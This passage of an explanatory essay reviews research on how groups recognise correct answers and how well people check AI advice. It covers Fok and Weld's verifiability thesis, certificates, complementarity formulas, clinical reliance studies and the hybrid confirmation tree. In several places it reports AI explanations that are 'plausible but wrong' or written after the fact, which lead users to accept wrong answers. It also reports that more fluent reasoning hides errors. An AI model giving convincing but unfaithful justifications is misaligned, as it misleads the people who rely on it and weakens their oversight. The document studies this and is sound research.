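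In the classes that talked, the right answer spread quickly, starting from two of 14 students in one class and three of 24 in another, even though the most common confidence rating among students who were wrong was 10 out of 10. In the silent classes, students improved no faster than they had when working alone, and on the Linda puzzle they did not improve at all. In one class that talked, no student had the right answer when the discussion began, and the class was still wrong when it ended.

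In online experiments, the researchers then told participants how 50 earlier people had answered the Linda puzzle. Nobody switched, even when 45 of the 50 had supposedly given the right answer. When the researchers instead told participants the correct answer themselves, 39 percent of those who had been wrong accepted it, and this rose to 78 percent when they added an argument. But only seven of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone could then justify it, compared with 25 of the 40 who accepted it after reading an argument.

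That difference affects whether an answer can spread further. The researchers gave new participants some of the bad justifications written by people who had accepted the answer on authority. Of the 35 who had started with the usual wrong answer, only one ended up with the right answer and a proper justification. Good arguments spread much better. In four chains of eight generations, people who had changed their minds wrote arguments that persuaded others about as well as the ones they had read, although the researchers passed on only complete arguments at each step. But in a further experiment, 18 of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument wrote out a complete one, so they must have worked out the missing steps themselves.

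Claidière and colleagues also modelled how far a right answer would spread if 10 percent of people found it alone and everyone else read one argument from the previous generation. If a sound argument convinces a fraction *T* of its readers well enough for them to pass it on, the share *p* of people with the right answer settles where

$$p = 0.1 + 0.9\,T\,p$$

In the experiment with incomplete arguments, *T* was about 0.33 for the complete arguments, which gives a *p* of 14 percent. Reading three arguments instead of one would raise it to about 29 percent. A single printed explanation is therefore much less effective than a conversation, in which people can hear the point several times and ask about the part they don't follow.

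People can also learn from others without argument. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion of the Wason task with auctions in which participants had conflicting interests. People learned as much as they did in ordinary groups, and they applied what they learned to new problems. The researchers attribute this to information pooling and feedback from payoffs. Students in the silent classes could also see other people's answers, but they got no feedback on which ones were right.

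### When arguments persuade less

All of these puzzles have answers that a listener can confirm in a minute or so. A rule inferred from examples is harder to confirm than to rule out. This is presumably why groups in Laughlin and colleagues' first experiment matched the best of four people working separately at rejecting errors, but not at recognising the correct rule. In a second experiment, groups had more time and examined five sets of evidence and hypotheses, and they matched the best individuals at both. Recognising a correct answer therefore seems to depend on how much evidence and time people have, as well as on what they know.

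Whether people accept a right answer may also depend on whether they like the conclusion. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi asked Argentine psychology students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. When the arguments were about everyday facts, the truth-wins rule fitted 79 percent of the groups' answers and the majority rule fitted 69 percent. When arguments of the same logical form were about abortion, truth wins fitted only 21 percent and majority fitted 48 percent.

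The apparent effect of content is less clear in the details. The first pair of percentages covers all of the groups' answers, while the second covers only the correct ones. Groups adopted the answer of a lone correct member in 27 percent of cases with the factual arguments and in seven of 17 cases (41 percent) with the abortion arguments, so lone correct members fared no worse on the controversial topic. They did badly on both, perhaps because the only options were "follows" and "does not follow" and many of them had guessed. Nearly all of the students were also on the same side of the abortion debate, so it is hard to tell how their opinions affected the results.

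A more worrying result of theirs involved invalid arguments for conclusions that students disagreed with. Students correctly rejected these arguments 77 percent of the time alone, but only 65 percent of the time in groups. When they worked alone again afterwards, the rate was 61 percent, so the discussion had apparently taught some of them a mistake.

Discussion can also make answers worse when nobody in the group has the necessary concepts. Trouche and colleagues discuss an experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993), in which groups of schoolchildren did worse after talking about a physics problem. To solve it, 13-year-olds had to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed. On a merry-go-round, for example, every horse completes a turn in the same time, but the outer ones travel faster. The children tended to follow whoever was most confident. Trouche and colleagues reply that the wrong answer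 may have had the better arguments, given what the children knew. This is a fair defence of the children's reasoning, but it also means that a listener without the right concepts can follow an argument carefully and still end up wrong.

Social ties seem to matter more when knowledge is hard to demonstrate. In *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential*, Kane (2010) found that a shared identity affects whether a group adopts such knowledge. People are more likely to judge an idea by its source when they cannot judge its merits.

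### Recognition without full understanding

These experiments bear on two premises of the argument that users must understand. Premise 2 says that people can accept right answers more readily than wrong ones only if they can recognise correctness themselves. The silent classes support this premise, because seeing other people's answers without reasons helped them little. The pairs studied by Zarnoth and Sniezek are evidence against it. If every pair had adopted the more confident partner's answer, 24 of the 36 would have been right. At most 29 actually were, so relying on confidence, which requires no knowledge of mathematics, would have produced at least 80% as many right answers.

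Premise 2 is therefore too strong. But relying on confidence, or on an experimenter's word, gives people no warning when it fails.

According to Premise 3, people must understand a correct answer to recognise it. In the Linda puzzle, the same two sentences prove the answer and explain it, so anyone who has confirmed the answer has also learned the reason for it. Of the 65 people who switched in Experiment 2, 62 could explain why, which fits the premise but doesn't show whether they needed the explanation or only the proof. In other tasks, the proof and the explanation are separate. Substituting 5 cents into the bat-and-ball puzzle confirms the answer without teaching a method, and most people who failed Amir and colleagues' loop puzzle could still tell a correct loop from a wrong one.

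Some evidence also suggests that people can recognize a right answer they only partly understand. In one experiment by Claidière and colleagues, a complete argument persuaded 59 people to switch to the right answer, but 20 of them could not then give a complete argument themselves. Some of the 20 may have trusted the stranger who wrote it. But in a similar experiment, being told that 45 out of 50 people had given an answer persuaded nobody, so trust in one stranger is unlikely to explain most of these cases. Many of the 20 probably understood enough of the reasoning to tell that it was right, but not enough to reproduce it.

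These experiments provide less evidence on how well people resist a bad argument when they don't already know the answer. Most participants who read a bad argument had already solved the puzzle. The altered Linda question came closer to a fair test, and only one person in 26 was persuaded by the unsound argument. But that argument had been written for a different question, and its flaw was easy to spot. No participant read a long, fluent argument for a wrong answer on a subject they knew little about.

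## Solving, checking and understanding an answer

The proof of the Linda puzzle also explains its answer, but this is true of few questions that people bring to an AI system. For most of those questions, "validate" could refer to any of three separate abilities. Solving a problem means finding the correct answer. Checking an answer means finding out, by any means, whether it is correct. Understanding an answer means grasping why it is correct, well enough to explain it or to solve a similar problem.

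Someone may spend ten minutes hitting dead ends in a large printed maze before giving up. If a friend then draws a route through it, they can trace the line and confirm in a few seconds that it never crosses a wall. They have checked an answer that they failed to find, as most people did with the loop puzzle in Amir and colleagues' experiment.

Checking without understanding is just as common. If an AI system reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm it without learning where the two numbers came from. Someone who understands the answer might explain that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares always splits into a product, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). They can use the same method to factorise 9,991, which is 100² − 3². But the person who only multiplied has equally good reason to be sure that 83 × 97 is right.

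It is also possible to follow an argument completely and miss the mistake in it. A well-known false proof begins with two equal numbers, *a* = *b*:

$$a^2 = ab$$
$$a^2 - b^2 = ab - b^2$$
$$(a+b)(a-b) = b(a-b)$$
$$a+b = b$$

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the last line reads 2 = 1. A reader who knows school algebra can follow each step, repeat the proof to a friend and use the same moves on another problem, which are the usual tests of understanding. The last step is wrong because it divides both sides by *a* − *b*, which is zero. Most readers look for the error only because the conclusion is absurd, and a plausible conclusion would not have prompted them to look.

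Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people notice such flaws. Each of 800 participants read one AI-written chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted flaws in many of the chains. When the chain contradicted itself, 69 percent of readers reported an error, compared with 66 percent when it included an invented detail and only 39 percent when it left out a necessary step. For chains without flaws, the figure was 16 percent. A missing step is hard to notice because every sentence on the page may be correct. A confident tone made readers less likely to report errors. People might do better with arithmetic than with moral questions, where they have no independent way to establish the right verdict.

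### Certificates

Computer scientists have a precise account of the gap between solving and checking. A school, for example, might have to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. The school can draw its exams as a diagram, called a graph, with a point for each exam and a line between any two exams that share a student. Scheduling the exams then means giving each point one of three colours, one for each slot, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This problem is called three-colouring.

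There are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to assign three colours to 100 exams. Good algorithms avoid trying most of them, but on the worst graphs every known method still takes time that grows exponentially with the number of points. Checking a finished timetable is tedious but easy, because it only requires checking that the two ends of each line have different colours. If 400 pairs of exams share a student, that takes 400 comparisons.

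The finished timetable is a certificate, extra material supplied with an answer that makes the answer quicker to check than to find. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP.

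The definition covers only the answer "yes". Finding a clash in one timetable does not prove that every timetable has one. Some graphs have a short proof that no colouring is possible. For example, four exams cannot fit into three slots if every two of them share a student. But nobody has found a type of certificate that stays short for every graph that cannot be coloured, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

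Fok and Weld compare three-colouring to an AI system that helps someone with a maze. The AI does the slow searching and draws a route, which the user checks by following it. The comparison is about human effort, because a computer can solve a maze quickly. Checking a maze route has the same limit as checking a timetable. If the route crosses a wall, the user knows that it is bad but not whether the maze has a way through. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability.

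In a maze, though, the user can also check a claim that there is no way through. The AI could highlight an unbroken stretch of wall that separates the entrance from the exit, and the user could trace it as easily as a path. So when an explanation lets the user check only one of the two possible answers, the cause can be the choice of explanation as well as the problem.

Fok and Weld also discuss a maze with three exits, where the user wants to know which exit has the shortest route. They conjecture that drawing only the route to the recommended exit would not help the user much, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would. A single route is surely not much help, because the user has nothing to compare it with. Whether three routes are enough depends on the maze. A route of 40 steps proves that an exit is at most 40 steps away, but not that there is no shorter route. If the maze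 has no loops, there is only one route to each exit, so the user can compare the three drawings to find the nearest exit. If it has loops, the user must either trust the AI that each route is the shortest or look for shortcuts, which is most of the work of solving the maze.

### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld extended demonstrability from human groups to AI advice. They consider cases in which an AI recommends an answer to a single question, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the decision. They argue that the explanation helps the person and the AI together be more accurate than either alone, which they call complementarity, only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer.

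The thesis counts against most of the explanations researchers had tried. The most common kind shows which features influenced the AI's prediction, such as a loan applicant's income or certain words in a hotel review. This describes how the AI reached its answer but usually doesn't help the user tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld treat checkability as a matter of degree. They expect highlighting 90 percent of a route through a maze would be useful, because the user would have little left to do.

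Highlighting evidence can make one answer checkable but not another. In one of their examples, a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The user only needs to read that sentence to check the answer. In another, the user asks whether a film review is favourable. The AI says yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme, but the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. To find out whether the rest of the review outweighs the highlighted parts, the user has to read all of it, and by then no longer needs the AI.

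Fok and Weld call this kind of failure "plausible but wrong". The AI gives a credible reason for a bad answer, so the explanation does not expose the mistake. They call a correct answer with a bad reason "right for the wrong reason". An AI might diagnose lung cancer from a scan but highlight a smudge outside the lung. The doctor has good cause for suspicion, but the patient may still have cancer, in which case dismissing the diagnosis because of the smudge means rejecting a correct answer. A doctor who avoids that mistake still has to examine the scan from scratch, so the AI has saved no time.

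To support their thesis, Fok and Weld compiled a table of 29 entries from earlier experiments, each pairing a task with a type of explanation. In 21 entries, the explanation did not let people check the answer, and there was no complementarity. Their tasks included predicting stock prices, income and reoffending, and spotting fake reviews. In five, the explanation did allow checking, and all five showed complementarity. Those tasks were quiz trivia, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. The other three are ambiguous because the pair was more accurate than either partner both with the explanation and when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

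### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, being able to check an AI's answer matters more than having an explanation that accurately describes how the AI reached it. Many researchers think explanations should have this second property, which is called faithfulness. An AI might pick an exit from a maze by a process nobody could follow, and only then draw a route to it. The route doesn't record that process, but if it crosses no walls, the exit can be reached. People do much the same when they answer on instinct and work out their reasons afterwards. A full list of the numerical weights in a large statistical model, by contrast, is entirely faithful but doesn't help someone decide whether the model's prediction is right.

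This is convincing for certificates, which prove an answer no matter where they came from, but less so when the user treats the explanation as evidence about the AI. The smudge outside the lung casts doubt on the diagnosis only if the AI relied on it, so a doctor learns nothing from unfaithful highlighting. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations may help people learn, over many decisions, what an AI is good at.

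Users seem to be poor judges of faithfulness. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1 to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers. Others saw a defence of the answer that a different model had written afterwards. Participants rated the defence as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for the trace. Traces are not fully faithful, but a defence by another model can hardly be more so. Feeling that they understood the AI also did little to help participants check its answers. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and were right about only 56 percent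 of them.

### Testing the thesis

Fok and Weld classified the explanations in their table after the results were known. If someone had classified them without knowing the results, the table would be very strong evidence, because only one of the 65,780 ways to choose five entries from 26 (leaving out the three ambiguous ones) picks out exactly the five successes. Some of the decisions were also close. Fok and Weld count written arguments about long documents as uncheckable in one experiment, but interactive explanations of long-form questions as checkable in another. This may be justified, since people who can ask follow-up questions can look for weak points. Still, a sceptic could suspect that the results influenced the labels, which is the same circularity that threatened the concept of demonstrability.

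Another weakness is that many of the failures come from tasks in which nobody could check the answer. Two people might submit identical loan applications, and one repays while the other defaults. No explanation based on the application can show which applicant will repay, because that depends partly on chance and on circumstances the application leaves out. Fok and Weld make this point themselves, and they class loan decisions and predictions of reoffending as judgmental tasks. That seems a poor fit, because whether someone repays a loan is a fact and not a matter of taste. These tasks more naturally count as failing Laughlin and Ellis's second condition, because they don't provide enough information for a solution. Under either classification, these entries are weak evidence about explanations, because even the best explanation would have failed.

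A better test keeps the task the same and varies the explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) does this in the maze experiment that Fok and Weld cite. Participants had to pick the real exit from four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but reduced it in 50 × 50 mazes. In a second study, participants who got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw no route. The list and the highlighting contain the same information, so the effort of checking made the difference.

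This supports the thesis, but it is weaker evidence of complementarity than the tick in the table suggests. The gain in accuracy came from an exploratory analysis and was relative to seeing the AI's answer without a route. The experiment also removed the problem of one-sided checking. The AI's route went through a wall exactly when its answer was wrong, so participants never saw a right answer supported by an illegal route.

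Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a similar comparison on a more realistic task at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were factually accurate, and different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were correct 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without help. When it was wrong, the evidence did not make raters less accurate (64.0 percent against 61.5 percent without help, a difference that could be due to chance). Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts were correct about 85 percent of the time when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters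 when it was wrong.

That last group had the same evidence, so having the means to check an answer is not enough. Seeing a finished verdict probably made the raters less inclined to use the evidence. The benefit of evidence also disappeared in a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. This fits the thesis, because people who can already check well have less to gain from help.

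The pattern was similar in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), where 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the paper's average accuracy and acceptance rates.

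| Material for checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they behaved quite differently. People with an AI explanation accepted nearly every answer, and this lowered their accuracy only slightly because most of the answers were right.

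Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to be checkable to be useful. They start from an ideal reasoner who has all the information the AI had and knows exactly how it bears on the answer. An explanation computed from that information and the AI's answer cannot tell this reasoner anything new. So when explanations help real people, it is by getting them to use information they already had, which need not involve checking the answer. For instance, a warning that the AI is often wrong could prompt users to rely more on their own knowledge.

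Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words, which cannot help anyone check an answer, raised it by 7. In the other, on the sentiment of product reviews, no explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points.

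The finding that random highlights improved accuracy refutes a loose version of the thesis, that uncheckable explanations never do so. The AI was much better than people at spotting fake reviews, so anything that led people to follow it more often would have made them more accurate. The finding does not refute the version about complementarity, since Fok and Weld's table lists this experiment among those without complementarity.

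Complementarity can be a crude measure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people answered 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, an AI model that newer ones have surpassed, had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, while the model alone scored 37.7 percent. This result would count as complementarity in a table like Fok and Weld's. But the margin over the model was less than one question, and people gained mainly by adopting the model's right answers, with no significant improvement on the questions it got wrong.

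The experiment by Palod and colleagues is harder to fit into this account. They chose questions that participants would be unable to check, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60 percent of the right ones and 54 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 6 points. The gap was 16 points for those who also read a defence of the answer, and 21 for those who read either the reasoning trace or arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues credit only the arguments for and against with helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the trace mostly made people accept more right answers without rejecting more wrong ones, but the gap was just as wide with the trace. Each condition had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

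The thesis implies that if participants could not check the answers, none of this material should have helped them. Fok and Weld could reply that these people had studied science at school and could check some of the steps. That is plausible, but it makes the thesis difficult to refute, since one could say that any explanation that helps must have allowed a little checking. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how well people can check an explanation before measuring whether it helps.

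### How much a checker needs to know

Fok and Weld point out that a route through a maze is useless to someone who doesn't know what counts as a legal move. In the easiest cases, the checker needs to know only what would make an answer correct. A school secretary can check an exam timetable without having heard of three-colouring, and checking a factorisation takes only multiplication. Checking Einstein's birthplace takes the ability to read and some reason to trust the source. A doctor who checks an AI's reading of a prostate scan needs to know more, including where the prostate is and what a dark patch may mean.

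Checking an answer that comes without a certificate is nearly as demanding as solving the problem. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they knew the solution to a problem judged a bare answer correctly 80 percent of the time. Those who said they could not solve it were right 47 percent of the time, no better than guessing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test. They judged AI answers to competition-level problems correctly 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9 percent when they also saw the AI's justification. Presumably they were working out the problems themselves and had little use for the justification.

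Checking also becomes almost as demanding as solving when it requires knowing what an answer leaves out. The student with the cubic equation could confirm each solution but not that the list was complete, and the user of the three-exit maze could confirm each route but not that it was the shortest. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the type of help made no difference to accuracy when people checked a simple fact, such as where the research took place. When they checked a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an AI explanation. A reader has to know the main finding to notice that a summary omits it. Similarly, a reader who can tell exactly which step is missing from an argument could probably have supplied it.

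An answer can be hard to check because checking takes too much effort or because it takes knowledge the person lacks. Anyone who can read knows enough to check the verdict on a film review, but checking takes as long as answering the question unaided. The patient who asked about simvastatin could read the AI's explanation with little effort but lacked the knowledge to test it.

As AI systems become more accurate, their remaining mistakes may take more expertise to spot. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, using other AI models as stand-ins for human readers. Justifications from the more accurate models tended to help these readers less in telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because the readers missed more of the wrong ones. Training models on people's preferences had a similar effect in some tests, perhaps because it made the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent.

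## When a person and an AI do better than either alone

Most experiments find that a person working with an AI is no more accurate than the better of the two would be alone. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which the combination beat both partners in only about 30 percent of cases and on average did worse than the better one. According to Premise 1 of the argument that users must understand, any gain depends on discrimination, the user's ability to accept right answers more readily than wrong ones. The results may therefore be disappointing because most users discriminate poorly.

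A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they are more accurate together than the better of the two is alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that two poor partners can meet this standard by being slightly less bad together. Measuring complementarity requires knowing the right answers, so a user cannot rely on that measurement to decide whether to accept the answer in front of them. Ferrario and colleagues argue, though, that a history of complementarity is some evidence that a pair's answers are reliable.

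### How good a checker has to be

The earlier formula for the accuracy of a user and an AI assumed that a user who rejects a right answer always ends up wrong. A more generous model lets the user work on the question after any rejection. As before, *q* is the AI's accuracy, and *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the user accepts a right and a wrong answer. After rejecting an answer, the user solves the question alone with accuracy *h*. This is an illustration, and it assumes that *h* is the same whether or not the AI was right. The pair is then right with probability

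$$P(\text{right}) = qa + q(1-a)h + (1-q)(1-b)h$$

The first term covers right answers that the user accepts, the second covers right answers that the user rejects and then finds again, and the third covers wrong answers that the user rejects and corrects. Subtracting *q*, the AI's own accuracy, leaves the errors that the user corrects minus the right answers that the user spoils:

$$P(\text{right}) - q = (1-q)(1-b)h - q(1-a)(1-h)$$

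The pair beats the AI when this difference is positive, which means that

$$\frac{1-b}{1-a} > \frac{q(1-h)}{(1-q)h}$$

The left side is the rate at which the user rejects wrong answers divided by the rate at which they reject right ones. The right side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the user's. The table gives this threshold for several pairs.

| AI's accuracy | User right 30% of the time alone | User right 50% of the time alone | User right 70% of the time alone |
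|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.3 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 21 | 9 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 44 | 19 | 8.1 |
| 99% | 231 | 99 | 42 |

The more accurate the AI is, therefore, the better the user must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones if the pair is to beat the AI alone. Suppose a user who is right half the time alone accepts 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, and so rejects wrong answers at 6 times the rate of right ones. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the pair reaches 82 percent. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the pair reaches just under 92 percent, which is worse than the AI alone. To improve on that AI, the user would have to reject wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate of right ones. A user who rejects 6 percent of right answers cannot do this, because even rejecting every wrong answer gives a ratio of less than 17.

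The assumption about *h* probably overestimates the user, because questions that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Users are likely to do worse on those than on the rest, which raises the threshold. Yes-or-no questions are a special case, because rejecting the AI's answer leaves only the opposite one, which is right whenever the AI is wrong. The threshold is then *q*/(1 − *q*), which again comes to 4 for an AI that is right 80 percent of the time and 19 for one that is right 95 percent of the time.

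At the other extreme, a user checks perfectly, as someone might when each answer comes with a certificate. Fok and Weld imagine two such people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. Their AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but both can always tell when it is. They accept its right answers and otherwise do the work themselves, so each person's accuracy with the AI is *q* + (1 − *q*)*h*, where *q* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy alone. This comes to 82 percent for Avery and 55 percent for Blake.

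Both gain from an AI that nobody would defer to, because they lose only the time it takes to reject its wrong answers. Avery and Blake discriminate equally well between right and wrong answers, but Avery ends up right far more often because each still has to do most of the work. With an AI that was right 99 percent of the time, Blake's perfect checking would raise accuracy only half a percentage point above the AI's own.

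### Who corrects whom

One can also study collaboration without a model of how people decide, by counting what happens to each answer. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record whether the person was right at first, whether the AI was right and whether the final decision was right, writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This gives eight possible reliance patterns. In four of them, exactly one partner starts out right:

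- **101:** the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice.
- **010:** the person keeps a wrong answer against right advice.
- **011:** the person gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one.
- **100:** the person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

Campagner and colleagues define three conditions. Human Correction holds when 101 is more common than 010, which means that the AI is more often wrong than right when the final decision matches the person's answer and not the AI's. Algorithmic Correction holds when 011 is more common than 100, which means that the AI is more often right than wrong when the final decision matches its answer and not the person's. Agreement holds when the final decision never departs from an answer that both partners gave.

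Their first theorem is that, under Agreement, a pair achieves complementarity exactly when both kinds of correction hold. The proof is a matter of bookkeeping. If the partners agree, the final decision is as good as either partner's answer. If they disagree, the pair gains on the AI in pattern 101 and loses to it in pattern 010, so

$$P(\text{pair right}) - P(\text{AI right}) = P(101) - P(010)$$

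Similarly, the pair's advantage over the person is P(011) − P(100). Complementarity requires both differences to be positive. This result holds whether or not the partners' errors are independent, but for the same reason it doesn't explain how the pair comes to side with the partner who is right.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to data from seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Some of the AI systems were real and others were simulated. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians whose first diagnosis was wrong accepted correct advice, and how often those whose first diagnosis was right rejected wrong advice.

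| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final decision | Took right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
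| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

Clinicians and AI achieved complementarity only in the last three studies, and in all three the clinicians had been slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

Clinicians in those four studies seem to have corrected the AI too often, rather than lost the will to correct it. They rarely gave in to wrong advice, and their main problem was ignoring right advice. In the knee study, they stuck to a wrong answer against right advice 238 times and gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 21 times.

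Clinicians took right advice equally often in the small-bowel and colitis studies, and those in the small-bowel study were better at resisting wrong advice. But only the colitis study achieved complementarity. When exactly one partner was right at first, it was the clinician in 55 percent of the colitis cases and 43 percent of the small-bowel cases. With clinicians behaving in much the same way, the teams beat the weaker AI and fell just short of the stronger one, as expected from the model's threshold. The dominance trap may still be real where people use a strong AI for years, or see its answer before forming their own. These clinicians had to give their own answer first, which probably made the trap easier to resist.

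The X-ray study had the largest gain but was the smallest study, with 288 decisions. It also broke the Agreement condition. In 16 decisions, clinicians abandoned a right answer that they and the AI shared, and in 10 they reached a right answer that neither had started with, for a net loss of 6. Campagner and colleagues cover such cases with a more general theorem, which requires the net number of corrections to exceed this net loss. The study met that requirement easily, because clinicians took the AI's right answer 38 times and its wrong one 5 times, for a net gain of 33.

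### A second person instead of advice

If people handle AI advice badly, one remedy is to withhold it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this procedure with ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The difference was 4.45 points when the researchers pooled the data.

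The difference comes from cases where the person and the AI disagreed, which were about a third of the total. The AI was right in most of these (21 percent of all cases, compared with 13 percent where it was wrong). People with advice switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Tie-breakers, who answered without advice, sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent of the time when it was wrong.

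Berger and colleagues analyse these figures with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to say yes. In this account, each piece of advice gives the user an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap, and the user accepts whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. The distance between the two average impressions, in standard deviations, measures discrimination:

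$$d' = z(\text{share of right advice accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong advice accepted})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A user who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all has a *d′* of 0, and one who accepts 84 percent of right advice and 16 percent of wrong advice has a *d′* of about 2. The pooled rates for people with advice give a *d′* of about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and accept too little advice.

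The second of these problems seems to explain more of the tree's advantage. If a tie-breaker's vote for the AI counts as acceptance, the tree's *d′* is about 0.5, hardly better than that of people with advice. The tree mainly sides with the AI more often, which helps because the AI is usually right when it and the person disagree. There were 21 cases of right advice for every 13 of wrong advice, so to beat the AI, a procedure has to reject wrong advice at more than 1.6 times the rate at which it rejects right advice. That ratio was 1.2 for people with advice and almost exactly 1.6 for the tree. On these averages, following the AI in every disagreement would have worked about as well as the tree.

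The averages hide differences between tasks. When people classified book reviews as positive or negative, they were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Advice could have matched the tree there only if people had become much better at telling when the AI was right. The fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier were the opposite case. The AI was right 87 percent of the time, but people were right only 51 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, so they added little as tie-breakers. In one version of that experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict with a statement of its accuracy beat the tree by 6 points.

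The researchers' companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), also found little complementarity. It compared the tree with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The tree was more accurate than the vote on every dataset, by between 2.3 and 10.4 points, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six.

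Correlated errors are a large part of the reason. If people are right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent and their errors are independent, the tree should be right nearly 83 percent of the time. But in the ten datasets, when the first person was right and the AI wrong, the tie-breaker was right only 47 percent of the time. People tend to get the same cases wrong as an AI does, so a second person from the same pool is a weak safeguard against the AI's errors.

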